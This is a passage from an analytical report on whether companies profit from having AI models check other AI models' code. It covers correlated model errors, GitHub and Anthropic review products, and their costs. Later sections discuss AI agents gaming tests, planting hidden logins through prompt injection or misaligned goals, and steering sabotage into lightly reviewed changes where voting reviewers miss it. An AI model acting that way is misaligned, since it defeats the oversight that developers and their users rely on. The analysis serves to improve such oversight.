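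All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, including models from other companies, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. A checker that resembles the generator is therefore more likely to approve the generator's mistakes.

In the same study, the researchers trained strong models on answers labelled by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two differed more, which suggests that a weaker model can contribute knowledge that the stronger one lacks. But the researchers also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

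Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

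These figures can't be used directly in the two-verifier example because they measure how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. The example requires the rate at which the second verifier approves errors that the first approved. It is a coincidence that both figures can be 60 percent. Some of the overlap may also come from mistakes in the leaderboards' answer keys, since two models that both gave the correct answer to a question with a wrong key would be counted as making the same error.

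Choosing models from different companies removed little of the overlap. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other features, overlap between models from the same developer was 7 percentage points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points higher on Helm. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, where overlap was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The same difference in accuracy added 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

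Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer should compare the models' mistakes on its own work before paying for both.

More recently, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. The false passes in the middle row of the earlier table have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were 0.21 instead, the second verifier would repeat about 37 percent of the first one's false passes, and accuracy would be about 79 percent. The second verifier would then provide roughly two thirds of the gain that an independent one would.

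The average is probably too optimistic for a company that buys the best models. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the judges' errors were assumed to be independent. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and which mistakes they share. The company can then choose a voting method to suit, since errors that most judges share affect a vote differently from errors concentrated in a small group.

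Even a different type of checker may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, mark work against written criteria. The developer of one decision model had warned that it could read some wording too literally. Language models told to watch for this still repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, and passing work from one kind of judge to the other helped little.

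The cause could be similar training, a marking convention that the criteria didn't mention, or disagreement among the human raters. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations. The difference matters to a buyer because if all the checkers are missing the same unwritten rule, writing it down would help more than paying for another model.

### Rubber Duck

In April 2026, GitHub released Rubber Duck, an experimental feature in which a model from one family reviews the work of a coding agent that runs on a model from another. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share data, methods or a base model. The reviewer looks for weak assumptions, missed cases and conflicts with other parts of the code, usually after the agent has made a plan, finished a complicated change or written tests.

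GitHub tested review by a different model on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems from open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed it. The pair closed 74.7 percent of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The share of a gap that a reviewer closes can sound larger than the improvement in score. If Sonnet alone had solved 40 percent of the problems and Opus 48 percent, Sonnet with the reviewer would have solved about 46 percent, which closes about three-quarters of the gap but is a gain of only 6 percentage points. GitHub reported that Sonnet scored 3.8 percent higher with the reviewer on long problems involving at least three files, and 4.8 percent higher on the hardest problems.

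The reviewer found serious faults, including a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which silently removed three of the four categories from every search. GitHub's explanation is that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots as when it wrote it, a point Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) also notes.

The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because GitHub's post gives no result for Sonnet reviewed by another run of Sonnet. Sonnet might have caught the overwritten entry itself if prompted to check again. The result also doesn't show that a weak checker is enough, because Sonnet's reviewer, GPT-5.4, was at least as capable as Opus 4.6, the model Sonnet was meant to match. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks GPT-5.4 no lower than Opus 4.6 on its capability index, which combines scores from many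 benchmarks.

A better experiment would give Sonnet the same amount of review from each of three reviewers: a second run of Sonnet, the stronger Opus from the same family, and a model from another company that is no more capable than Sonnet. The second run would measure what review adds when the model stays the same. If the other company's model helped more than the second run did, the likely reason would be that it works differently from Sonnet.

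GitHub has since extended the idea without publishing such a test. In May 2026, it added Claude reviewers for agents that run on GPT models and upgraded the reviewer for Claude agents to GPT-5.5, but its announcement contained no new measurements. Copilot Fusion, which followed in October, chooses models automatically and sometimes has one model criticise another's answer. Mynavi News' *GitHub Copilot Fusion一般提供開始、Claude Codeに迫る性能でコストは約半分* (2026) reports a score of 60 for Fusion on an index of coding agents, two points behind Claude Code running Opus 5.5. That score is for the whole system and doesn't measure how much the criticism contributed.

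### One developer's logs

Users who mix models often say that the second one catches what the first missed. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), gives unusually detailed figures. Over five weeks, the developer had a model from another company review 51 pieces of work that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the software counted twice. About a quarter of its findings were wrong, and Claude discarded those after checking the code.

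These numbers are anecdotal, as the developer says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the code had changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. Claude also decided which findings were real. Most importantly, the developer didn't run a second Claude review of the same work, which might have found many of the same bugs.

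The developer's repeated trials of single models address the question more directly. On one programming task, Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction at four levels of effort, while Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. On a third, no model from any company succeeded. These examples are too few to show how common each pattern is, but the first two clearly show failures that running the same model again didn't fix.

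### ReviewBench

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), GitHub's benchmark for AI code reviewers, provides more systematic evidence. Introduced in October 2026, it contains 219 pull requests from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages. Its mix of languages and project sizes matches GitHub as a whole, but it includes fewer tiny changes because review matters more for larger ones.

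GitHub needed an answer key listing the real problems in each pull request to score AI code reviewers. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, the team collected possible problems from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, software analysis tools and AI models. It merged duplicate reports, then judged each problem against a common set of criteria. GitHub compares systems mainly by recall, the share of problems in the key that a system finds.

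As with DoorDash's figures, recall is probably overstated, because the key leaves out any bug that all of these sources missed. Reviewers that resemble the AI models used to build the key may also have an advantage, since the key is more likely to include the kinds of bugs they notice. ReviewBench partly addresses the first problem by having an AI judge decide whether findings outside the key are valid. But the same judge scores every reviewer, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest it may favour those similar to itself.

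GitHub used the benchmark to compare GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and combinations of the two. With a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3 percent of critical bugs and the best mixture caught 66.2 percent, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*. The mixture therefore missed about an eighth fewer critical bugs (33.8 percent instead of 38.7 percent).

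This is much better evidence for the third premise than Rubber Duck, because the mixture and the single model had the same budget. The single model's budget could go to more runs or more reasoning instead of a second model, so extra spending on review can't explain the improvement.

The true advantage may still be smaller than 4.9 points. As 송 reports, GitHub points out that mixed setups include single-model ones as a special case, so the best mixed score can never be lower. The search for the best mixture therefore also had more setups to try, and when scores vary by chance, the highest of many tends to be inflated by luck. If the key contains 200 critical bugs, for example, the whole difference is about ten bugs. Running the two winning setups on new pull requests would show how much of the advantage remains.

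The test also used two of the strongest models available, so it supports adding a different model but doesn't show whether a weaker one would help. A cheaper, less capable model might have added more for the same money because it could be run more times, or it might have found only the bugs that Sol and Opus already caught. Recall also has to be weighed against false alarms.

### What repeated runs achieve

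An earlier GitHub experiment shows how much a company can gain without mixing model families. The test, reported in October 2026, used Lite, the least thorough version of Copilot's code review. It compared the existing single-reviewer version with a new one that combined several independent runs of a model into one review.

Recall rose by 13.6 percent compared with the control, while the cost per review fell by 8 percent. As judged by an AI model, the share of comments that led programmers to change their code rose by 8 percent. The comments also shifted from minor problems toward critical and moderate ones.

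These are relative changes, so a reviewer that had found 50 percent of the problems would now find about 57 percent. On ReviewBench, the mixed setup's relative gain over the best single-model setup is 8 percent. These gains don't show that repetition works better than variety, because the two tests used different baselines. The Lite test started from a single reviewer, which is the easiest baseline to improve on, while the ReviewBench test started from the best that one model could do with $3.

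The two tests also measured different things. In the Lite test, GitHub estimated recall from how much further human review each change needed. If programmers became less careful after seeing a fuller AI review, that estimate could rise without the AI finding more bugs.

Because the new version's several runs cost less in total than the old version's single run, each run probably used a smaller model or less reasoning. If so, the result is partly about weak checkers, since several cheap reviewers did better than one expensive reviewer even though they all came from the same model. GitHub concludes more generally that several small reviewers with complementary strengths often do better than one stronger model for the same price.

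### How to combine the findings

Running several reviewers means deciding which findings to keep. Lite uses voting. Copilot groups reports of the same problem and shows a comment only if enough reviewers raised it. GitHub's example is a change to a program that stores product details. All three reviewers noticed that an expiry time was in the wrong unit, and two noticed that renaming a product would leave old data behind. One warned that the program would crash if a product was missing, but another file already handled that case.

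Requiring one vote lets the false alarm through, requiring two removes it and keeps both real bugs, and requiring three loses one of the real bugs. The right threshold varies between pull requests, and nobody knows it in advance.

Voting can also lose the main benefit of using different models. A bug that one model can't detect may get only one vote, from the other model. Voting treats agreement between copies of one model as strong evidence, although a shared misunderstanding can lead them all to raise the same false alarm. Hossain and colleagues' warning about agreement between judges applies here too.

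Copilot's more thorough versions use another model to check each finding instead of counting votes. This model can open files outside the change, so in the example it could discover that the program already handled missing products. It could also keep a report of a real bug that only one reviewer had found. GitHub says this method produced better findings in its experiments, though it is slower and costs more. Using different models is therefore more useful when a person or another model also investigates their disagreements.

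GitHub's products mix models less widely than its ReviewBench result might suggest. By December 2026, the Lite version consisted of four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna. Balanced, the middle version, used three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra checking the findings. Both models came from OpenAI. Balanced had become the default in October, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). Only Max, the most thorough and most expensive version, used different models as reviewers, with eight reviewers across three models.

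## Whether the gain is worth more than the checking costs

The net value of a review to a company is the value of the errors it avoids, minus the cost of computing, the delay while programmers wait, and the time people spend on false alarms. The fourth premise requires this net value to be positive and higher than what the same money would buy elsewhere.

Suppose each review costs $1 to run, and reviewing 100 changes finds 20 real bugs and raises 25 false alarms. Catching a bug early saves an hour of a programmer's time, a false alarm wastes ten minutes, and the programmer costs $100 an hour. The bugs caught are worth $2,000. Computing is the smallest cost at $100, and the false alarms cost $417, which leaves $1,483. If programmers also sit idle for four minutes during each review, the delay costs another $667 and the net value falls to $817.

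In practice too, human checking can take most of the time. Help Net Security describes a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, in which automated analysis took about 10 hours and validating the results took about 80. Researchers checked 312 candidate vulnerabilities and confirmed 99, an average of about 48 minutes of validation per confirmed vulnerability. Programmers also spend time checking comments that turn out to be right. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

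The value of catching a bug depends on what would have happened otherwise. A review saves very little if a test would have caught the bug an hour later, but catching a bug that would have deleted customers' data could save more money than years of reviews cost.

A check that is better than no check may still be a poor use of money. If another dollar per change bought a generator that prevented 30 of the bugs without raising any false alarms, the company should buy the better generator first. It could then add the review, but only if the review is still worth its price on the better generator's work, which has fewer bugs.

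### Verifying answers or generating more of them

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the same amount of computing on mathematics and science questions. One was to generate many answers and take a majority vote. The other was to generate fewer answers, have the model verify each one several times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict, and choose the answer with the highest average verdict.

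Earlier comparisons had made verification look cheap because they counted only the answers. With 32 verifications of each answer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters could match majority voting using a quarter as many answers. But each verification also takes computing. If a verification is λ times as long as an answer, then S answers with V verifications each cost as much as this many answers alone:

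cost = S(1 + λV)

The trained verifiers in the study could write up to twice as much as the generator, so λ was 2. Generating one answer and verifying it 32 times therefore took as much compute as generating 65 answers, which is enough for a good vote.

When Singhi and colleagues counted all the computing used, voting performed better on small budgets and verification performed better on large ones. The table shows how much more computing verification needed to match voting and to achieve the gain in the last column. AIME is a mathematics competition for advanced school pupils.

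| Model | Questions | Computing to match voting | Computing for the gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Voting stops improving after roughly 128 answers, because by then the most common answer rarely changes. A verifier can still pick out a correct answer that only a few attempts reached. This helps most on hard questions, and the gain over voting was up to 30 percent on the hardest MATH problems. For a buyer with a small budget and ordinary questions, though, the gain from verification was not worth the cost of checking.

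The result applies less directly to weak checkers, since the same model wrote and verified the answers. If the verifier had a tenth of the generator's parameters, 32 verifications would take about as much computing as generating 6.4 answers, instead of 64. That saving would roughly cancel an eightfold disadvantage if the small verifier judged as well as the large one, which it often won't. A verifier trained for the job also needed up to 16 times less computing than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

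Majority voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct fixes for the same bug are rarely identical, so a software company can't just count votes. Its realistic alternative to a reviewer is to use a stronger generator or give its current one more time.

### Checking or a stronger generator

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, released as a research preview in 2026, comes closer to that choice. It picks one of three procedures for each programming task. It can give the task to one model. It can have a cheap model try first and pass the task to a stronger one if the draft fails a check. Or it can have one model write a draft, a model from another family criticise it, and the first model revise it once.

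The second procedure, called a cascade, is meant to save money by using the strong model only when a check rejects the cheap model's draft. Suppose the cheap model costs $1 per task, the check 20 cents and the strong model $5. If the check accepts 70 percent of drafts, the average task costs $2.70, a little over half the price of using the strong model every time. Each false alarm wastes $5 on a second attempt, and the customer gets bad work whenever the check passes a bad draft.

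GitHub compared HydraFusion with Claude Opus 5 and counted the cost of every draft, critique, revision and retry. On TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, HydraFusion scored 4.9 points higher and cost an estimated 67 percent less. On DeepSWE, which requires larger changes to software projects, it scored 1.5 points lower and cost 36 percent less. On GitHub's own benchmark, built from real Copilot sessions, it scored 0.1 points lower and cost 65 percent less.

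These figures are biased in HydraFusion's favour because GitHub refined it on the same three benchmarks and reported the best configuration. They also don't separate the effects of the three procedures, so much of the saving could have come from giving easy tasks to cheap models, with no critic involved. HydraFusion shows that a system with checks can compete with a stronger generator on price, but not how much the checks contributed.

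### What Copilot's three tiers cost

GitHub's figures for Copilot code review, reported by Help Net Security in December 2026, come from real use and include a price for each level of checking.

| Tier | Median cost per review | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.19 | 57% | about 4 minutes | 1.4 million pull requests (with Balanced) |
| Balanced | $1.18 | 61% | about 4 minutes | 1.4 million pull requests (with Lite) |
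| Max | $7.90 | 67% | 12 minutes | 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft |

If each change contains two real issues, Lite finds 1.14 of them on average, at a computing cost of about 17 cents each. Balanced finds 1.22 for another 99 cents, or about $12 per additional issue. Max costs $7.71 more than Lite and finds another 0.20, or about $39 per additional issue. For a company that already uses Balanced, moving to Max costs $56 per additional issue.

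At $100 an hour, $12 pays for about seven minutes of a programmer's time and $39 for about 23. A bug that reaches customers probably costs more than that, but a misleading comment in the code may not. The first few cents of checking are therefore worth spending for almost anyone, while the last few dollars make sense for code where mistakes are expensive.

The average change may contain fewer than the two issues assumed. Balanced leaves just over one comment per review, and 75 percent of its comments point to real issues. If it finds 61 percent of all issues this way, the average change contains about 1.35. Finding each additional issue would then cost about $18 with Balanced and $57 with Max.

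Max's figures also come from a different sample, so the comparison with the other two tiers is shaky. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft may write code with more bugs, or with bugs that are easier to find. Max left about two comments per review. Either the internal changes contained more issues than the others, or more of Max's comments were wrong. Testing all three tiers on the same pull requests would settle this.

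Dismissing false alarms can cost more than running the review. If Balanced leaves one comment per review, a quarter of its comments are wrong, and each wrong one takes ten minutes to dismiss, false alarms cost about $4 per review, over three times the price of the computing. The savings from a tier that raises fewer false alarms can therefore cover its higher price. Of the three tiers, Balanced had the highest share of valid comments. If Lite's share were 70 percent, Balanced would save about 80 cents' worth of time per review on false alarms, most of the difference in price between the two.

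When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, a review cost $15 to $25 depending on the complexity of the change and took about 20 minutes, according to ITPro. The value for money depended heavily on the size of the change. Reviews of changes longer than 1,000 lines found 7.5 issues on average, compared with 0.5 for changes under 50 lines. If the large changes cost $25 to review and the small ones $15, each issue found cost about $3 in large changes and $30 in small ones.

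Sellers now encourage customers to spend more on the changes that need it. When Lite and Balanced became generally available in August, GitHub (2026) recommended Lite for straightforward changes and Balanced for complex or security-sensitive ones. Anthropic offers three levels of depth and lets administrators limit monthly spending (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). GitHub applied the same principle to its cross-model reviewer, Rubber Duck, which the coding agent uses "sparingly", at the points where a second opinion is most likely to help (GitHub, 2026).

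### What the demand is for

According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, use of Copilot code review grew tenfold in less than a year after its launch in April 2025, and it accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Over 12,000 organisations had it review every pull request automatically.

Those customers weren't paying the full price. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes* quotes GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, as saying the company had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" of Copilot. Since June 2026, reviews have used credits according to the computing they need. A business subscription costs $19 a month and includes $19 of credits. At the costs GitHub measured, those credits would pay for 100 Lite reviews, 16 Balanced reviews or two Max reviews. The early growth therefore shows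 that companies want reviews at a subsidised price. The 1.4 million pull requests in GitHub's later experiments are better evidence that many still want them after the pricing change.

One reason for the demand is that AI produces code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests. The company took until the tenth month to reach that target. By then the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

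AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical human reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company's share of reverted changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these coarse measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company also didn't assign AI tools at random, so other factors could have affected the results.

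At this company, then, AI review partly replaced human review instead of adding to it. That can make a check profitable even if it finds no more bugs than a person would. An AI review that saves a colleague 15 minutes is worth $25, not counting the value of any bugs it finds. In terms of the alignment tax, such a check lowers the cost of producing software without necessarily improving its quality, so a company that replaces human reviewers with AI may end up with as many errors as before.

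The company could probably afford most reviews easily, given what it already spends. By April 2026, it was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who submitted changes. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, so this came to about $19 per pull request. A Lite review would add 1 percent to that cost, a Balanced review 6 percent and a Max review about 41 percent. An Anthropic review at its launch price would roughly double the cost.

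Survey respondents also describe human review as a bottleneck, though companies that sell solutions ran some of the surveys. ArmorCode, a software security company, surveyed 200 security and technology leaders, and 40 percent chose the volume of AI-written code awaiting human review as their biggest software security challenge, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

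*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* concludes from its interviews that a growing volume of changes may lead teams to adopt AI review, but it found no support for the idea that adoption ends their difficulties with volume. Some teams simply review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from AI developers and found that human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. Sellers of AI reviewers therefore also have to compete with the cheapest alternative, which is skipping review.

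### Who gains from mixing models

Demand for checking creates demand for varied checking only if some seller profits from supplying the variety. GitHub is well placed to profit because it resells models from several developers. A mixture of OpenAI and Anthropic reviewers caught about five points more of the critical bugs than the best single model for the same $3, which gave GitHub a better product to sell whichever developer supplied the models. GitHub can also replace a supplier whose model falls behind.

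Even so, GitHub mixes reviewers only in Max, its most expensive tier, so it evidently doesn't think variety is worth having at every price.

A company that develops its own models has less reason to use a rival's model as a reviewer. It can run its own model at cost but has to pay full price for the rival's. If running its own model costs half the list price, the rival's has to find twice as many additional bugs per dollar of list price as its own to be worth buying. Using a rival's reviewer also means showing the rival unreleased code and admitting to customers that the company's own reviewer misses things.

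The Japanese technology publication @IT summarises Anthropic's process for Claude Code in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. Claude writes about 90 percent of the code. Before an engineer submits a change, another Claude agent with no memory of writing it reads the changed lines. The submitted change then goes through Code Review, and any finding that its agents confirm blocks the change until someone fixes the problem or explains why it doesn't matter.

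The number of people who must approve a change depends on its risk. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automatic checks. Ordinary changes to the product need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, and it watches the rates of reverted changes and incidents while it cuts human review. The team reasons that if those rates rise, it has only moved the human work elsewhere. This is close to a test of net value, measured in people's time.

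Conventional tests, programs that look for common coding mistakes, and a gradual release to users still give the process another kind of variety, because they can catch errors that Claude doesn't recognise. These checks cost little to run and don't depend on a competitor. The team's reverted changes fell by 40 percent, so Anthropic has little commercial reason to add a rival's model, although the fall doesn't show how many more bugs a rival's model would have caught.

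A reseller can lose access to the models it mixes. Cursor, a popular programming tool, offered models from several companies, including OpenAI. In June 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's maker. Shah and Kalia, reporting for Reuters, put the price at $60 billion in shares. SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026). The deal would make Cursor, which had been a neutral seller of other companies' models, part of a company that competes with them.

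On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the final day. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models before then. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives a reason other than competition: OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership.

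Whatever the motive, the decision affected competition. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argues that it turned access to models into a way to compete and would push model developers to tie their models more closely to their own tools. But IDC also points out that programmers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Customers can therefore combine different companies' models themselves, as DoorDash did when it tested scouts and reviewers. They then have to choose the models, connect them and resolve disagreements between them, which a small company may not find worthwhile.

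The incentive to mix model families lies mainly with resellers and large customers. The developers of the best models have reasons to sell checking by their own models alone, and they control resellers' access to those models.

### Whether better generators will shrink the gain

Generators keep getting cheaper and better, which could reduce the value of checking. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding*, OpenAI said Sol scored half a point higher than Astra on one coding test at about a twentieth of the cost. A company might spend the savings on another attempt instead of a reviewer.

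Cheaper models lower the price of a review but not the time people spend on false alarms. Suppose a better generator leaves one issue per change instead of two, and the price of a Balanced review also halves. The computing cost per issue caught stays just under $1. But if the reviewer still raises a false alarm in every fourth review, the cost of dismissing false alarms doubles, from about $3.40 to $6.80 per issue caught. Reviewers therefore have to become more precise as generators improve. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers missed far more of the strong generators' mistakes.

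The usual reply is that people give better generators harder work, which creates new errors. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines as AI use increased, and features and bug fixes made up a larger share of the work. Anthropic's figures show that reviewers find more problems in larger changes. Singhi and colleagues also found the largest gains from verification on harder problems. A study by the monitoring company New Relic found that AI-generated code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in running software as code written by engineers and reviewed by their colleagues.

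None of this evidence compares the value of checking before and after a generator improved. New Relic's comparison suggests that AI-written code needs checking, but it doesn't show whether that need is growing or shrinking. He et al. tried to separate the effects of three successive Claude models on developers' output, but couldn't because each release coincided with a rapid rise in use. A better test would have the same reviewer examine work from several successive generators, on the tasks people gave each one at the time, and count the confirmed issues per change.

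There is stronger evidence that the total amount of checking will grow. Changes to Anthropic's shared code rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Unless the average change became much smaller or simpler, errors per change would have had to fall by over 90 percent to keep the daily number of errors from rising.

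## Whether the errors buyers pay to catch are the ones alignment needs caught

The fifth premise links profit to safety by assuming that the checks companies buy also catch alignment failures. A company usually pays to catch a failure only if it knows the failure might be there and expects to bear some of the cost. Suppose a clinic has an AI agent write its appointment system and pays for an AI reviewer to check the code. The table lists four ways the agent's work could go wrong.

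| Failure | Does the clinic see it? | Would the clinic pay to catch it? | Do product reviewers look for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system books two patients into one slot | Yes, within days | Yes | Yes |
| The system sends patients' details to advertisers, as the clinic's manager asked | Yes, but the harm falls on patients | Only if it fears fines or lost patients | Only if the code breaks a rule they enforce |
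| The code recognises the clinic's tests and returns the expected answers without doing the work | Not until it fails in use | Yes, but it can't easily tell which reviewers catch it | Sometimes |
| The code contains a hidden login that works for a single username | Probably not until someone uses it | If it fears sabotage | Some security reviews do |

### Visible bugs and harm to other people

Double bookings are the easiest case because patients complain about them. Sellers compete to find faults like this, and that competition can still produce thorough checks. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, an Anthropic team plotted how many bugs its code review found at different levels of thoroughness, then chose a setting with very high recall. The team concluded that extra robustness was cheap. Some visible bugs are also alignment failures. If the agent understood an instruction not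 to double-book and ignored it, the clinic would pay to catch the double booking whatever its cause.

Harm to patients is different because the clinic doesn't bear all of it. Suppose a check costs $10,000 a year and prevents $50,000 of harm to patients but only $4,000 of harm to the clinic. The clinic has no financial reason to buy the check, even though it prevents far more harm than it costs. A law that made the clinic compensate patients for the harm would give it a reason.

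The interests of buyers and other people overlap most in security, since a company that leaks its customers' data usually suffers too. Help Net Security reports that GitHub said it had detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities from January to October 2026. But the buyer decides how much checking is enough. GitHub's standard AI scan examines selected files within a time limit, and the company offers a deeper scan for occasions such as major releases and audits. A buyer may not think the deeper scan is worthwhile if the vulnerabilities it could find would mostly hurt other people.

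A reviewer can also approve harmful code because the buyer asked for it. According to @IT, Anthropic's reviewer compares each change with its stated purpose and with the rest of the software. If a clinic states that a change is meant to send patients' details to advertisers, code that sends them correctly will match that purpose. The reviewer might still raise a privacy problem, but the clinic can dismiss the comment.

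### Work shaped to pass the check

When code detects the tests, the clinic sees only passes. It would pay for a reviewer that caught the trick, but the usual measures of quality don't help it choose one. Most major review tools rely on tracking what happens in production, a metric that DoorDash criticises. GitHub, for example, tested its Lite reviewer by counting the comments that led programmers to change their code. A reviewer can do well on that measure while missing every fault that programmers also miss.

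Benchmarks have a similar problem, since the answer key for GitHub's ReviewBench is most likely to leave out faults an agent has disguised well.

Automatic repair adds another difficulty, because a repair can pass review by hiding a problem instead of fixing it. Help Net Security describes how a customer can now use one command to have Claude submit a change, review it and deal with the feedback. The danger is milder than over-optimisation in training, because what the agent learns from revising one change doesn't carry over to the next.

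Some lessons do carry over, though. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that when an agent discovers a new type of bug, the company adds a warning to the instructions Claude reads before it writes code. That should prevent many repeats, but it also gives the generator a partial list of what reviewers look for.

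### A rare, deliberate defect

The hidden login causes no problems until somebody uses it. An agent might add one because it read a document in which an attacker had planted instructions (prompt injection), or because training gave it goals its developer never intended. The code could look the same in both cases, so a company that pays to stop attackers may also catch sabotage by a misaligned model.

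Anthropic is such a company. Clinton lists malicious changes from a compromised or prompt-injected agent among the threats the company's reviews should stop. Staff test new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, and the company monitors its agents as it would monitor employees who might betray it. Clinton doesn't say how many of the planted changes the reviewers catch. Because people design these tests, the changes may be easier to spot than ones a capable model would write to deceive a copy of itself.

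Ordinary measurements are unlikely to reveal such defects. If an agent hid a defect in one of every 100,000 changes, a random benchmark of 219 pull requests, the size of ReviewBench, would have about a 0.2 percent chance of including one. A team that rereads a random 1 percent of its approved changes would have a 1 percent chance of selecting any particular defect, and the reader would still have to recognise it. With defects in 20 changes, the chance of selecting at least one would still be only 18 percent. Anthropic improves these odds by sampling riskier changes more heavily, but that helps only if the defect is in code that looks risky.

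### How voting discards what only one reviewer saw

A reviewer may find a hidden defect that the customer never hears about. Help Net Security points out that voting in Copilot's Lite tier can drop a fault that only one of its four reviewers spots.

| Fault | Chance that each reviewer finds it | Chance that at least one of four finds it | Chance that at least two of four find it |
|---|---|---|---|
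| Ordinary bug | 60% | 97% | 82% |
| Subtle defect | 10% | 34% | 5% |

Voting keeps most reports of ordinary bugs but discards about 85 percent of the subtle defects that some reviewer had found. It would do even more damage in a group of different models, where one model could find a defect every time and always be outvoted by three that share a blind spot.

Sellers filter because false alarms waste their customers' time, and GitHub lists less "noise" among its improvements to Copilot's reviews. Anthropic's Code Review also uses votes, but according to @IT, the agents that vote on a finding are not the ones that searched for bugs, so a bug that only one agent noticed can survive if the voters confirm it. The voters might still dismiss a deliberate defect if it came with a plausible explanation.

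GitHub's advice to check simple changes lightly makes sense for accidental errors, which are less likely in those changes. But an agent trying to hide something would choose the kind of change that gets the least attention. A company could cheaply reduce both problems by keeping the findings that lost the vote and having a person read a sample of them.

### When the saving comes from removing people

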